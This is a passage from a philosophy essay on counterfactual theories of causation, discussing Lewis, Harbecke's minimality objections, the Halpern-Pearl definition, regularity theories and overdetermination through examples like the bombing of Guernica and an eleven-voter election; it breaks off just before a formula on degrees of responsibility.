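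The refinement weakens the argument from Suzy's throw. If the only essential feature of the effect is that the bottle breaks, then losing one essential feature is the same as losing all of them, and the top row of the table also gives the right answer. The double standard makes a difference only when an effect has several essential features. McDonnell also gives an example of this, adapted from Douglas Ehring. Someone throws potassium salts into a fire, and the flame turns purple and sets the curtains alight. Without the salts there would have been a flame but not a purple one, so the salts caused the purple flame. If we remove the purple flame completely, the curtains don't catch fire, so the purple flame caused the curtains to burn, even though the salts did not.

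On the double standard, then, a cause of an event's cause need not be a cause of that event. This would let Lewis avoid the result that a colliding moon helped to destroy Guernica by setting off a planet's implosion. But McDonnell accepts that it would also undermine Lewis's treatment of preemption, which relies on causal chains.

The double standard does not exclude the sum of the bombing and the implosion itself. If both are essential to the sum, removing it completely means supposing that neither occurred, and then the town survives. Lewis is committed to the same test, since he says in the postscripts that supposing away the sum of two events is just supposing away both events. So Lewis had already proposed removing every part at once, which lets in irrelevant parts however easy they are to remove.

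### The war and the museum specimen

On 24 November 1940 German bombers attacked Bristol, and a fire at the city museum destroyed a fig specimen in its botanical collection. Harbecke argues that Lewis's theory makes the Second World War a cause of the specimen's destruction. To keep cause and effect distinct, he counts only the part of the war that came before the destruction. He finds this result misleading, because the war was enormous and almost nothing in it had any bearing on the specimen. The bomb that started the fire seems a better candidate, or perhaps the whole air raid. He adds that on Lewis's theory the entire history of the universe from 1900 until that day would also be a cause.

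Whether Lewis's theory has these results depends on how we imagine the events not occurring. If the war was fragile, meaning that any difference in detail would have made it a different war, the smallest change that removes it can be trivial. For example, just before the raid, a sailor in Alexandria drops a cigarette that he actually kept hold of. The bombers still reach Bristol and the specimen burns. The same change also removes the exact history of the universe since 1900. But if we remove the war completely, no German bombers attack Bristol.

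| Candidate cause | After the smallest change | After complete removal |
|---|---|---|
| The raid on Bristol | The specimen burns | The specimen survives |
| The war up to the raid | The specimen burns | The specimen survives |
| The universe from 1900 to the raid | The specimen burns | There is no fire, and perhaps no museum |

Even if we treat the war as robust, the smallest change that removes it may leave a war just different enough to count as another one, and that war's bombers could still reach Bristol. For the specimen to depend on the war, we have to remove the war completely.

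Any acceptable theory has to count the raid as a cause. Using the smallest change would rule out the war and the universe as causes, as a defender of Lewis might want, but it would also rule out the raid. Lewis therefore needs complete removal, which makes all three count as causes.

Harbecke's examples still work, but the war example is weaker than it first appears. When people suppose that there had been no war, they think of the war as a robust event, one that could have occurred without the sailor or his cigarette. Saying that the war destroyed the specimen does not imply that everything in the war helped destroy it. A curator could write in the catalogue that the museum lost the specimen to the war, and nobody would object.

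It sounds absurd that the last forty years of the universe's history caused the fire, but it is hard to know what we are supposing when we remove them. The universe may have ended in 1900, or it may have continued with a completely different history. If it ended, there was no fire in 1940 because nothing was left to burn, and the same reasoning makes those forty years a cause of everything that happened in 1941. The bombing and the implosion are a better objection to Lewis, because we understand well enough what it would be for each of them not to happen.

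### Depressions and bankruptcies

Lewis was uneasy about supposing such large events away. He finds it puzzling to ask what would have happened if an economic depression had not occurred. Many of the firms that went bankrupt may have come into existence during the depression and because of it, so it is unclear whether we should assume that they would still have existed otherwise. The further we depart from what actually happened, Lewis says, "the more we lose control over our counterfactuals", because there are more similarities and differences to balance against one another, and we have never settled exactly how to balance them.

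This is a problem only when different ways of removing the event give different answers. If Europe had been at peace in 1940, German bombers would not have attacked Bristol, however we imagine that peace. The fate of a firm that owed its existence to the depression is much less clear.

Lewis turned to piecemeal causation to avoid such questions. An event *c* is a piecemeal cause of *e* if both can be divided so that every part of *e* depends on some part of *c*, directly or through a chain of dependence. We might then show that the depression caused a wave of bankruptcies by finding that one mill closed because its bank had failed, that a shop closed because the mill had, and so on, without having to imagine the 1930s with no depression.

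If the effect is small, one part of the cause can be enough to produce it. Lewis imagines raising his arm while a machine monitors the nerves and draws a trace on a screen. The trace appears before his arm has gone up, but he can still say that raising his arm caused it, because an early part of the action did. In the same way, the war caused the destruction of the specimen because the raid did. This makes good sense of how historians often talk.

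Questions about parts can be hard too, though. Nolan (2013), in *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals*, considers whether Alexander the Great won the battle of Issus partly because the Persian king Darius fled. The answer seems to depend on what would have happened if Darius had stayed. He might have kept up a successful resistance, or Alexander's men might soon have killed or captured him.

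A more serious difficulty is that the definition places no condition on the rest of the cause. The bombing is part of the sum of the bombing and the implosion, and every part of Guernica's destruction depends on the bombing, so the sum is a piecemeal cause. The last forty years of the universe are a piecemeal cause of the fire in Bristol for the same reason. Piecemeal causation leaves Harbecke's problem unsolved, as he says. It also makes the problem worse, because the sum of the bombing and a coin's landing heads in Lisbon failed Lewis's original test but counts as a piecemeal cause.

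Lewis could reply that piecemeal causes are causes only in a derivative sense, since he says that we might well speak of them as causes, not that his analysis counts them as causes. But this doesn't explain why people speak this way about the depression and never about the bombing plus the implosion. Requiring every part of a piecemeal cause to contribute to the effect would exclude the implosion, but it would also exclude the depression, because many of its parts, such as quiet afternoons at banks that survived, contributed nothing to the effect.

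In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis tries another approach, which avoids having to say what it is for an event not to occur. We consider a substantial range of ways the cause might have been different, none too distant from what actually happened. If the effect would have varied across that range in whether, when or how it occurred, the cause influenced it, and causation is a chain of such influence. Lewis compares this to wiggling the parts of a complicated machine to see what else wiggles. We can now connect the war to the specimen without imagining peace, because in a slightly different war the bombers might have gone to Cardiff. But the bombing plus the implosion still counts as a cause, because varying the bombing changes what happens to Guernica, whatever happens to the planet.

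### How historians suppose events away

Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, compares historians' ways of constraining such suppositions with Lewis's. Lewis supposes that a small miracle brings about the change and that the earlier past stays the same. The historians Reiss discusses ask how the change could have come about, given what they know about the period, and reject a supposition if nothing at the time made it likely.

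One of Reiss's examples is Yuen Foong Khong's study of the 1938 Munich agreement, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Khong asks what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler instead. Because Neville Chamberlain was too confident in appeasement to do this, Khong asks whether someone else could have been prime minister, and finds three plausible candidates who favoured confrontation: Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill. Hitler might then have backed down, his own officers might have overthrown him, or war might have begun in 1938. Khong argues that even this earlier war would have been no worse than the one that began in 1939. His conclusion is meant to hold in all three cases, so he does not need to know which would have happened.

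Other cases are harder to settle. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein consider whether the Soviet Union would have retaliated if the United States had attacked the missile bases in Cuba in 1962. They think an air strike that killed several hundred Soviet soldiers might have provoked a different response from an invasion that caused tens of thousands of casualties and toppled Fidel Castro. The response would also have depended on pressures that nobody can now assess, so they conclude that we cannot know the answer.

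The historians' method involves backtracking, which Lewis excludes for good reason. A Churchill government would have differed from Chamberlain's in many ways before it confronted Hitler, perhaps by rearming faster. If things had then gone better, the confrontation might not have been the reason. Reiss concludes that these historians are looking for what made a difference to the course of history rather than for causes in the philosophers' sense, and he thinks this suits their purposes better.

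But Lewis's method is not obviously better for a war. Suppose a small miracle in Hitler's brain on 31 August 1939 makes him call off the next morning's invasion of Poland. His army is still at the border, and he could give the order again a week later. The miracle might only delay the war, and bombers might still reach Bristol in November 1940. To get a lasting peace we need an earlier or larger change, and there are many to choose from. Greene (2020) argues in *Historical counterfactuals, transition periods and the constraints on imagination* that Lewis cannot leave the transition from actual history to the supposed change entirely vague.

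### Stating the alternative

One option is to state the alternative explicitly, as contrastive theories of causation do. On these theories, Socrates' drinking hemlock rather than wine caused his death, but his drinking hemlock rather than jumping from a tower did not. Structural causal models represent the alternatives as values of a variable. If the only values for what Socrates drank are hemlock and arsenic, he dies either way, so the hemlock makes no difference to whether he dies. Adding wine as a possible value means that the hemlock does make a difference. McDonnell argues that these theories leave the problem unsolved, because someone still has to choose the relevant alternatives.

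Moving the problem does help with large events, because it makes people say what they mean. Comparing the actual war with a Europe at peace is far more informative than saying "without the war". Still, Greene rejects the suggestion, from the philosopher James Woodward's theory, that we can treat changes to history simply as interventions. A variable with the values "war" and "peace" does not specify how the peace came about. If German officers had overthrown Hitler in 1938, or if Britain had made peace with him in the summer of 1940, the specimen in Bristol would probably have survived in either case. But in the second case German troops might still have been in Paris.

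## Requiring that causes contain nothing irrelevant

Harbecke considers requiring causes to be minimal, meaning that they contain nothing irrelevant to the effect. This is meant to stop Lewis's theory from counting the bombing of Guernica plus a planet's implosion as a cause of the town's destruction. He tries four ways of making the requirement precise and is not satisfied with any of them.

### Testing every part

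The simplest way is to test each part of a candidate cause separately. The parts of a sum are the smaller events that make it up, any sum of some of them, and the whole sum itself. On this version, *c* is a cause of *e* if and only if the following holds for every part *p* of *c*:

*¬O(p) □→ ¬O(e)*

Two air forces bombed Guernica, the German Condor Legion and the Italian Aviazione Legionaria. Suppose either alone would have left half the town standing. The destruction then depends on each attack and on the two together, so the bombing is a cause. The bombing plus the implosion is not a cause, because the town would have been in ruins with or without the implosion.

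This works only if we divide the bombing into two parts. The bombing also consisted of many explosions, and Harbecke considers one of them, that of a German bomb with the serial number 16,429. If that bomb had not exploded, Guernica would still have been in ruins. This part of the bombing therefore fails the test, so the bombing does not count as a cause of the destruction.

Harbecke's next version tests only the essential parts of an event, meaning those without which it would not have been the same event. The bombing of Guernica would presumably have been the same event without bomb 16,429, so we can ignore that bomb.

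This is hard to reconcile with his definition of a sum. A sum occurs exactly when all its parts do, so every part is essential to it, and without bomb 16,429 the sum of all the explosions would not have occurred. To ignore that bomb, we have to treat the bombing as a more robust event that could have occurred with slightly different bombs. But a robust event may have very few essential parts. If the Second World War could have occurred without any given one of its battles, no battle is essential to it. There may be nothing left to test except the war as a whole, and the war is again a cause of the burning of a fig specimen in Bristol.

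Harbecke does not discuss this difficulty, but he raises a related one. An event with no smaller parts automatically meets the requirement, as long as the effect depends on it. Suppose our list of events includes the complete state of the universe just before the destruction of Guernica, but none of the events that make up that state. Then that state is a minimal cause of the destruction.

### Dividing without end

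To avoid relying on a list, Harbecke considers dividing events by region. An event that occupies a region of space and time has a subevent in every smaller region within it, and the event counts as a cause only if the effect depends on all of these subevents. This rules out the state of the universe as a cause, because the effect does not depend on some of its subevents in distant galaxies.

Harbecke objects that if there are no smallest regions, nobody could ever finish the test. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a claim about infinitely many cases can be true even if nobody can check them one by one, and there may be a method for settling it. For example, Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, study counterfactuals about infinite sequences of states, such as the movements of a lift that never stops running. They allow for cases where worlds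 get closer and closer to the actual one but none is closest, and prove that a computer can still decide whether such a counterfactual is true.

The worse problem is that nearly every event quickly fails the test. The bombing fails because the explosion of bomb 16,429 is an irrelevant subevent of it, whether or not there are smallest regions. When Nora pressed the switch on her kettle, a few skin cells at the edge of her thumb moved too, and the water would have boiled without them. On this version, then, her pressing the switch did not cause the water to boil.

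Harbecke's last version therefore goes back to essential parts and tests only an event's essential subevents. We then need to know what makes a subevent essential. Lewis can't say that the essential parts of the bombing are the ones that did the damage, because he wants to define causation without using causal terms.

Harbecke asks whether closeness between worlds could provide a definition instead. The definition would rely on the rule that removing an inessential subevent always takes a smaller departure from the actual world than removing an essential one. He sees no reason to accept this rule, and it seems to be false. When a soldier fires a rifle, pulling the trigger is essential but the recoil is not, because he could have fired a gun without recoil. Yet the easiest way to prevent the recoil is to prevent him from pulling the trigger, so removing the recoil does not take a smaller departure.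 Harbecke adds that even if the rule were true, it would only rank the subevents, and we would still have to say where in the ranking the essential ones begin.

None of this need be a problem for interventionists, who use structural causal models and can rely on causal knowledge to build them. They can find out which bombs hit buildings and which landed in fields, and "the parts that did the damage" is then a good answer.

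### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Finkbeiner and Siber observe that causal analysis commonly requires minimality, although Lewis's original theory does not. The best-known example is the Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation, which dates from 2001. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave it a simpler form. A candidate cause is a set of variables *X* with particular values *x*, and it is a cause of a fact *φ* if and only if three conditions hold:

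- **AC1.** *X* actually has the values *x*, and *φ* is actually true.
- **AC2.** There are other values *x′* for *X*, and a (possibly empty) set *W* of other variables, such that *φ* would be false if we set *X* to *x′* and held *W* at its actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller set of variables contained in *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary counterfactual test. Holding other variables fixed is a way to deal with preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But his rock did not actually hit it, and if we hold that fixed and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle stays whole. Her throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because the bottle would still break without it, whatever we held fixed.

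Halpern explains AC3 with the example of someone who drops a lit cigarette and sneezes. Preventing both would prevent the fire, but so would preventing only the dropping of the cigarette, so the sneeze is not part of the cause. Likewise, stopping the raid is enough to save Guernica, so the raid and the planet's implosion together are not a minimal cause. The definition does not consider how hard an event would be to prevent, so it treats the implosion and a coin toss alike.

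AC3 is close to the reverse of Harbecke's requirement. Harbecke requires every part of a cause to pass the counterfactual test, whereas AC3 excludes a candidate if any smaller part of it passes. The table compares AC3 with the first version of Harbecke's requirement and treats each air force's attack as a single event with no further parts.

| Case | Testing every part | Halpern's definition |
|---|---|---|
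| Both attacks are needed to destroy the town | Each attack is a cause, and so are the two together | Each attack is a cause, but the two together are not |
| Either attack would be enough | There is no cause | The two together are a cause, but neither is on its own |
| The raid destroys the town while a planet implodes | Only the raid is a cause | Only the raid is a cause |

Halpern calls each attack in the second row "part of a cause". He thinks treating the first two cases differently is arguably an advantage of his definition.

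### A thousand bombs

Suppose that 1,000 bombs fall on a town and that any 400 of them would be enough to destroy it. Let each bomb have a variable, *B₁* to *B₁₀₀₀*, which is 1 if the bomb falls and 0 if it does not. Let *D* be 1 if the town ends up in ruins. Then:

*D := 1 if B₁ + B₂ + … + B₁₀₀₀ ≥ 400, and 0 otherwise*

To save the town, we have to stop at least 601 bombs, so that no more than 399 fall. Any 601 will do, so every set of 601 bombs satisfies AC2. No smaller set does, because stopping 600 bombs leaves 400, and holding any of those at their actual values keeps them falling. So on Halpern's definition the sets of 601 bombs are causes of the destruction, and no single bomb is.

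Halpern's definition improves on testing every part. Under that test, no bomb or set of bombs caused the destruction, since the town would have been in ruins even if any one of them had not fallen. Under Halpern's definition, the destruction has causes, and they still exclude what is irrelevant. A bomb that fell into a lake ten miles away would not belong to any of these causes, because a set of 601 that included it would contain only 600 of the bombs that hit the town, and stopping those would not be enough to prevent the destruction.

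But there are about 3 × 10²⁹⁰ sets of 601 bombs, and any two of them have at least 202 bombs in common. It is hard to believe that the destruction of one town had so many causes, none of which did anything that the others did not. The set of all 1,000 bombs is not a cause either, because it contains smaller sets that pass, so if the bombing was the sum of all its bombs, the bombing did not cause the destruction.

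A modeller can avoid this result by replacing the 1,000 bomb variables with one variable for whether the raid took place, so that the raid counts as a single cause. This is reasonable if we only want to know about the raid, but whether the large event is a cause then depends on the choice of variables, not on AC3. Halpern also notes that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. Every bomb is part of a cause, so we can still say that each contributed.

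Adding variables can also change the result. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that has two sufficient causes, and it also happens with the bombs. Suppose that 400 to 999 bombs would start a moderate fire, that all 1,000 start a severe one, and that either fire destroys the town. The actual fire is severe, so there is no moderate fire. If we hold that fixed and stop one bomb, there is no fire of either kind and the town survives. Each bomb is now a cause by itself, and no set of 601 bombs is a cause, because every such set contains smaller causes.

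Halpern thinks this is appropriate, because someone who includes such variables evidently cares how the effect came about. But the supposition is strange, since 999 bombs would have started a moderate fire. And if we want to know whether one particular bomb was a cause, it is awkward that two correct models of the same raid give different answers.

The test always finishes, because Halpern's models have finitely many variables that an intervention can set, and so only finitely many smaller sets to check, though there may be a great many. Halpern proves that checking AC3 is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast for every large model.

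### A version for followers of Lewis

AC2 is about setting variables from outside, which is not how Lewis thinks about counterfactuals. But a follower of Lewis could adopt the same kind of minimality. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, describe each possible world by its facts together with a list of causal rules. One world is closer to the actual world than another if it does at least as well both in keeping the actual rules and in matching the actual facts, and better in at least one of these respects. Some facts are then jointly a cause of an effect if and only if:

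- those facts and the effect are all actual;
- if all of those facts had been different, with the same background conditions, the effect might not have occurred;
- if only some of them had been different, with the same background conditions, the effect would still have occurred.

The word "might" replaces Halpern's practice of holding other variables fixed. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock might have hit the bottle, as the rules require, or it might not have, as in the actual world. A world where it hits keeps one more rule, but a world where it doesn't matches an actual fact that the other does not. Neither counts as closer to the actual world, so the bottle might have survived, which makes Suzy's throw a cause.

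Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that their definition agrees with Halpern's in every model of this kind without causal loops, so it gives the same sets of 601 bombs. Unlike Lewis, they do not require that any two worlds be comparable in closeness. The more important difference from Lewis is that their worlds already contain causal rules. They show that minimality does not depend on the idea of an intervention, but they do not attempt to meet Harbecke's challenge, which was to define minimality without any causal information.

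### Whether minimality is justified

Halpern's definition excludes the sneeze and the planet, but that may not be enough reason to accept AC3. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, complains of not having seen "any argument that defends minimality as a principle of causal reasoning". Dyrkolbotn agrees that a theory needs some way to exclude irrelevant variables, but objects that AC3 also excludes some that look relevant.

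Suppose that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, then changing her dose alone would have saved him. Julie is a cause by herself, and AC3 rules out Jane as even part of a cause. Now suppose that Julie's only options were half a dose and a whole one. Saving Bob would then require changing what both of them did, so Jane is part of a cause. Jane and Julie do the same things in both cases, and it is hard to see why Jane's role should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

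Dyrkolbotn then replaces Julie with Mary and Mia, who each give Bob 99% of a lethal dose. Stopping any two of the three poisoners would save him, but stopping only one would not. Jane is again part of a cause, although her share of the poison has fallen from a third to about a fifth.

Halpern discusses a case like that of Jane and Julie. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. His definition counts only the first company as a cause. He says the right answer is unclear, since the law would typically count the second company as contributing, and he suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame to deal with the difference.

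Instead of requiring minimality, Dyrkolbotn proposes presuming that a possible cause is an actual one unless there is evidence that something blocked it. The evidence must be a further fact that is not itself one of the causes. The fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle is such evidence. Jane's poison, however, was in Bob's body along with Julie's, and nothing shows that Julie's dose stopped it from working.

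This proposal handles the bombs well. Each bomb would have been needed if enough of the others had not fallen, and nothing blocked any of them, so each is a cause. The planet is not even a possible cause, because the town's fate would not depend on it however many bombs we removed. A theory can therefore exclude irrelevant things without excluding any that contributed. But Dyrkolbotn counts only single variables as causes, so the proposal gives no condition for when many variables together make up one large cause.

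Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. Beckers (2021) says in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that testing definitions against examples has not produced agreement, and recommends going back to one of Pearl's original ideas, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. This would give minimality a purpose, because any condition we can remove while leaving the set sufficient was not helping to produce the effect.

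### Regularity theories

The idea is older than structural models. Regularity theories say that causes are events of kinds that effects of a certain kind regularly follow. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill took the cause of an event to be the whole collection of conditions sufficient for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains, the philosopher J. L. Mackie refined this in the 1960s and 1970s by allowing for several alternative collections, none of which contains anything redundant. A house might burn down because of a short circuit, together with oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler, or because of an arsonist with petrol, together with oxygen. In the simplest case, the regularity has this form:

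*(C₁ ∧ C₂) ∨ D₁ ↔ E*

Here *C₁* and *C₂* are together sufficient for *E*. Neither is redundant, and *C₁* is not sufficient by itself. The pair is not necessary, since *D₁* would also be sufficient. Mackie called *C₁* an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. On his theory, *C₁* is a cause of *E* if *C₁* and *C₂* are both actually present.

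If 1,000 bombs fall and 400 are enough to produce the destruction, then any 400 of them form a sufficient collection with nothing redundant in it. Mackie's definition uses these collections, whereas Halpern's uses sets of 601, the smallest number of bombs whose absence would have prevented the destruction. There are even more sets of 400 than of 601, but Mackie's causes are the members of the collections, not the collections themselves. So there are only 1,000 causes among the bombs, which is much easier to accept.

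Mackie's theory excludes the planet's implosion if it and the bombing are separate conditions, since the bombing is sufficient without it. Harbecke points out, however, that regularity theories also depend on how finely we divide the conditions. Suppose we count "a bombing during the implosion of a planet" as a single kind of event. Events of this kind are sufficient for destruction, and the collection contains no smaller condition to remove.

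Later regularity theorists have a possible reply. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May required that the list of alternatives also contain nothing redundant, and Michael Baumgartner added that a cause must remain non-redundant when we add further suitable conditions to the list. If we add "a bombing" as a separate condition, "a bombing during an implosion" becomes redundant, because there is a bombing whenever it is present. This solves the problem if we may list two such closely related conditions together, so the reply depends largely on which conditions count as suitable.

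Whether Jane counts as a cause also depends on how we describe Julie's dose. Julie's whole dose was sufficient without Jane's half, so Jane seems redundant. But if we describe Julie only as having given *at least half* a dose, that condition is sufficient only together with Jane's dose, and Jane is a cause. Mackie's requirement does not determine which description to use.

It is also doubtful that these theories can avoid causal assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas and Günther argued in 2024 that Baumgartner's theory can define causation in non-causal terms or apply to the standard test cases, but not both. They accept that their own regularity theory has the same problem. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) keeps Mackie's requirement but assumes that physical causal connections already exist, and uses the requirement to explain what we learn about them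 from causal claims.

### Accepting causes with idle parts

Lewis could instead drop the minimality requirement, accept that some causes have irrelevant parts, and use a theory of explanation to show why nobody should mention the planet. For Lewis, to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Someone who asks why Guernica was in ruins would learn nothing useful from hearing about the implosion.

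This approach fits much ordinary talk. Harbecke suggests we might accept that the bombing and the howling of the town's sirens caused the destruction, although the sirens probably did no damage. A strict minimality requirement would make many such statements false. He thinks this is a more serious objection to a theory of explanation than to a theory of causation, but he would allow slightly redundant causes if necessary. We would then have to decide how much redundancy counts as slight.

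The main difficulty for Lewis is that, if a moon's collision set off the implosion, a causal chain links the collision to the town's destruction, so his theory still implies that the collision caused it. That is false, and saying that the collision is not worth mentioning does not make it true. To avoid the result, Lewis would have to rule out chains that reach a sum through an idle part and continue through a working one, which requires knowing which parts are idle.

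A modeller can accept larger causes with fewer problems by first finding the minimal causes, then calling any larger event that contains one a cause in a loose sense. The raid of 1,000 bombs is then a loose cause of the town's destruction, because it contains sets of 601 bombs that are minimal causes. The raid together with the sirens is also a loose cause, as is the bombing plus the implosion. Including the implosion is not a problem as long as we trace causal chains only through minimal causes.

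## Effects of many small contributions

All eleven voters in an election vote for Mr B. If any one of them had voted for his opponent, Mr B would still have won by ten votes to one, so his victory does not counterfactually depend on any single vote. Yet the votes alone decided the result. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes of equal status are present and fewer would have been enough for the effect.

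In the postscripts to *Causation*, Lewis says that overdetermining causes must either all count as causes or none do. Where common sense gives no firm answer, he would accept the answer of whichever theory does best on clearer cases. But landslides are common, and a theory on which they have no cause is incomplete.

### Each contribution or only the sum

Suppose two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, distinguishes two views of what caused the shattering. According to individualism, each throw was a cause. According to collectivism, neither throw was a cause by itself, and only their sum was. The choice between them depends on what a theory requires of a cause:

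| Requirement | Verdict on the two throws |
|---|---|
| The effect would not have occurred without the cause | Collectivism |
| The cause and the laws of nature together guarantee the effect | Individualism |
| The cause belongs to every minimal sufficient set of conditions actually present | Collectivism |
| The cause and effect belong to a process of a kind that usually involves a chain of dependence | Individualism |
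| Altering the cause would alter whether, when or how the effect occurred | Individualism |

On Mackie's theory, both throws are causes if a cause has to belong to at least one minimal sufficient set, as an INUS condition does, but neither is a cause if a cause has to belong to all of them.

The simple counterfactual test supports collectivism only if removing a sum means removing all its parts. The sum of the eleven votes occurs exactly when all eleven do, so the smallest change that removes it is for one voter to switch, and Mr B still wins. Neither the individual votes nor their sum then counts as a cause. Lewis avoids this result by supposing that none of the votes occurred, but by the same rule the bombing of Guernica plus a distant implosion can count as a cause.

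Schaffer defends individualism partly by noting how much each throw resembles ordinary causes. Someone who knows about only one of the rocks can predict that the window will break and explain afterwards why it broke. If the vandal had thrown that rock harder, the window would have broken sooner or more violently. A complete physical process also runs from each throw to the window, and many theories use such processes to identify the real cause in cases of preemption. He concludes that when there is redundancy, the absence of counterfactual dependence is only weak evidence that something is not a cause.

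He also asks what a collectivist thinks each rock did. If it did nothing, it is mysterious how two rocks together could break a window. If it caused part of the shattering, it is hard to see why it was not a cause of the shattering. Even a small contribution can be a cause, as when one last straw breaks the camel's back, and each rock's contribution would have been enough by itself.

Individualism may sound wrong when we describe the contributors as a group. People tend to think of nine causes when they hear about nine riflemen, but only one when they hear about a firing squad. Schaffer's explanation is that once the squad is the topic, mentioning a single rifleman changes the subject. He thinks collectivists have no comparable explanation of why people think of separate causes when the contributors are described separately.

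Overdetermination is very common and doesn't require a rare coincidence, such as two rocks hitting a window at once. When one big rock breaks a window, its left half would have broken the window without the right half, and the right half would have done so without the left. The halves arrive together because ordinary forces hold them together. Schaffer takes a similar example from Mackie, in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut although part of the hammerhead would have been enough.

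The best reply for a collectivist comes from Swanson's *Indeterminacy in Causation*, although Swanson is not a collectivist. Suppose a second, stronger window breaks only if two rocks hit it. Individualists describe both windows the same way, as hit by two throws that were each a cause. But catching one rock would have saved the strong window and not the weak one. Anyone protecting windows needs to know this, and a list of causes leaves it out. An individualist can answer that the list is correct but incomplete, and add that the weak window would have broken anyway. That seems right to me for rocks, but an individualist who gives this answer concedes that the interesting facts are about dependence and not about which throws were causes.

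Votes are a harder case for individualism than rocks because no single vote could have elected Mr B, whereas each rock could have broken the window alone. Knowing how one person voted is not enough to predict the result. Six votes together could elect him simply because six is a majority. To count each vote as a cause, an individualist has to make a weaker claim, for instance that each belongs to a set of six votes that was just enough to elect him.

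Definitions with weaker requirements count more things as causes. Swanson reports Jonathan Livengood's finding that several definitions based on structural models count every abstention as a cause of the winner's victory in a simple-majority election. In a plurality election with three or more candidates, they count every vote as a cause of the victory, including votes for the losers. If enough other people had voted differently, switching a vote from the third-place candidate to the runner-up would have changed the result.

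### Disjunctive causes

Perhaps the cause is the fact that at least one of the contributions occurred, rather than any single contribution or their sum. The window would have survived if neither vandal had thrown a rock, so the shattering depends on the fact that at least one of them did. This requires no special rule for removing sums, because a disjunction is false only when all its alternatives are.

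Sartorio (2023) argues in *A good cause* that some effects have only a disjunctive cause. In one example, a runaway trolley is heading towards a man trapped on the main track. Part of the track is broken, so the trolley would derail before reaching him. Switcher sends it onto a side track that rejoins the main one just before the man. At the same time Reconnecter, unaware of this, repairs the broken section. The trolley takes the side track and kills the man.

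Sartorio thinks that if the main track had never been broken, Switcher would not have caused the death, because flipping the switch would only have changed the trolley's route to the same place. The track is mended by the time it matters, so she thinks Switcher did not cause the death in this case either. Reconnecter did not cause it, because the trolley never used the section he mended. The sum of their actions did not cause it either, because a whole cannot contribute if none of its parts does. But the man would have lived if neither had acted. The remaining candidate for a cause is the fact that Switcher flipped the switch or Reconnecter mended the track.

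Lewis would probably reject the claim about Switcher. In the postscripts he imagines throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one that happens to work. He counts throwing the switch as a cause of the result, even though it made the result less likely, because a chain of dependence runs through the unreliable system. A similar chain seems to run along the side track.

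Sartorio does not extend her conclusion to firing squads, because a separate process runs from each shot to the victim's injuries. But the simple pattern of dependence is the same in both cases, because the death occurs if either person acts and not otherwise. If she is right that the cases differ, a counterfactual theory has to represent the processes as well as the choices.

A disjunctive cause is also awkward in the election case. Mr B's victory depends on the fact that at least six of the eleven voters voted for him, but that fact more or less is his victory. Since cause and effect must be distinct, it can't cause him to win, though it can cause him to take office the following month.

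### Whether there is always an answer

An earlier case of Sartorio's, which Swanson discusses, has one cause and many effects. A soldier with a single bullet could save any one of several comrades from the enemy, but only one. He can't choose, so he does not shoot, and they all die. Sartorio holds that his not shooting caused each death, since he could have prevented any of them, but did not cause all the deaths taken together, since most would have happened whatever he did. This would be a counterexample to a principle called causal additivity:

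*If c caused e₁ and c caused e₂, then c caused e₁ and e₂ together.*

Whether he caused the deaths taken together depends on what we mean by "the deaths". If we mean their sum, understood as an event that requires every one of them, then by Lewis's test his not shooting caused it, because not all of the victims would have died if he had fired. Roberta Ballarin draws this conclusion, and adds that on Lewis's theory he caused none of the individual deaths. This is the reverse of what Sartorio says.

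Swanson thinks that for each comrade, it is indeterminate whether the soldier's not shooting caused that death. He reaches this view by combining Lewis's definition of dependence with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals. Lewis says it is false that the composer Bizet would have been Italian if he and the composer Verdi had been compatriots, because Verdi might have been French instead. Stalnaker says it is neither true nor false, although it is true that either Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French. In the same way, if the soldier had fired, one of his comrades would have lived, but nothing settles which, so it is indeterminate which death he caused. Additivity still holds, because no way of settling the matter makes him a cause of each death without making him a cause of them all.

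Swanson treats the two rocks similarly. It is indeterminate whether either throw individually caused the shattering, but the fact that one or the other occurred determinately caused it. This avoids giving the pair a mysterious power, and it distinguishes the weak window from the strong one, where both throws are determinately causes.

The argument about the soldier does not apply to the vandals. If the first vandal had not thrown, the window would still have broken, because the other rock was already on its way. Stalnaker and Lewis agree about this, so the claim that the window would not have broken is false rather than indeterminate, and the indeterminacy must have another source. Swanson suggests that it may be indeterminate which of the two processes is complete, but he does not work out the details, and both rocks seem to reach the glass.

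### Degrees of responsibility

A vote in a landslide seems to matter less than a vote in a close election, even if both are causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference. They start from an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows other variables to take values they did not actually have. A vote is then a cause if the result would have depended on it after suitable changes to other votes. Let *N* be the smallest number of such changes. Then:

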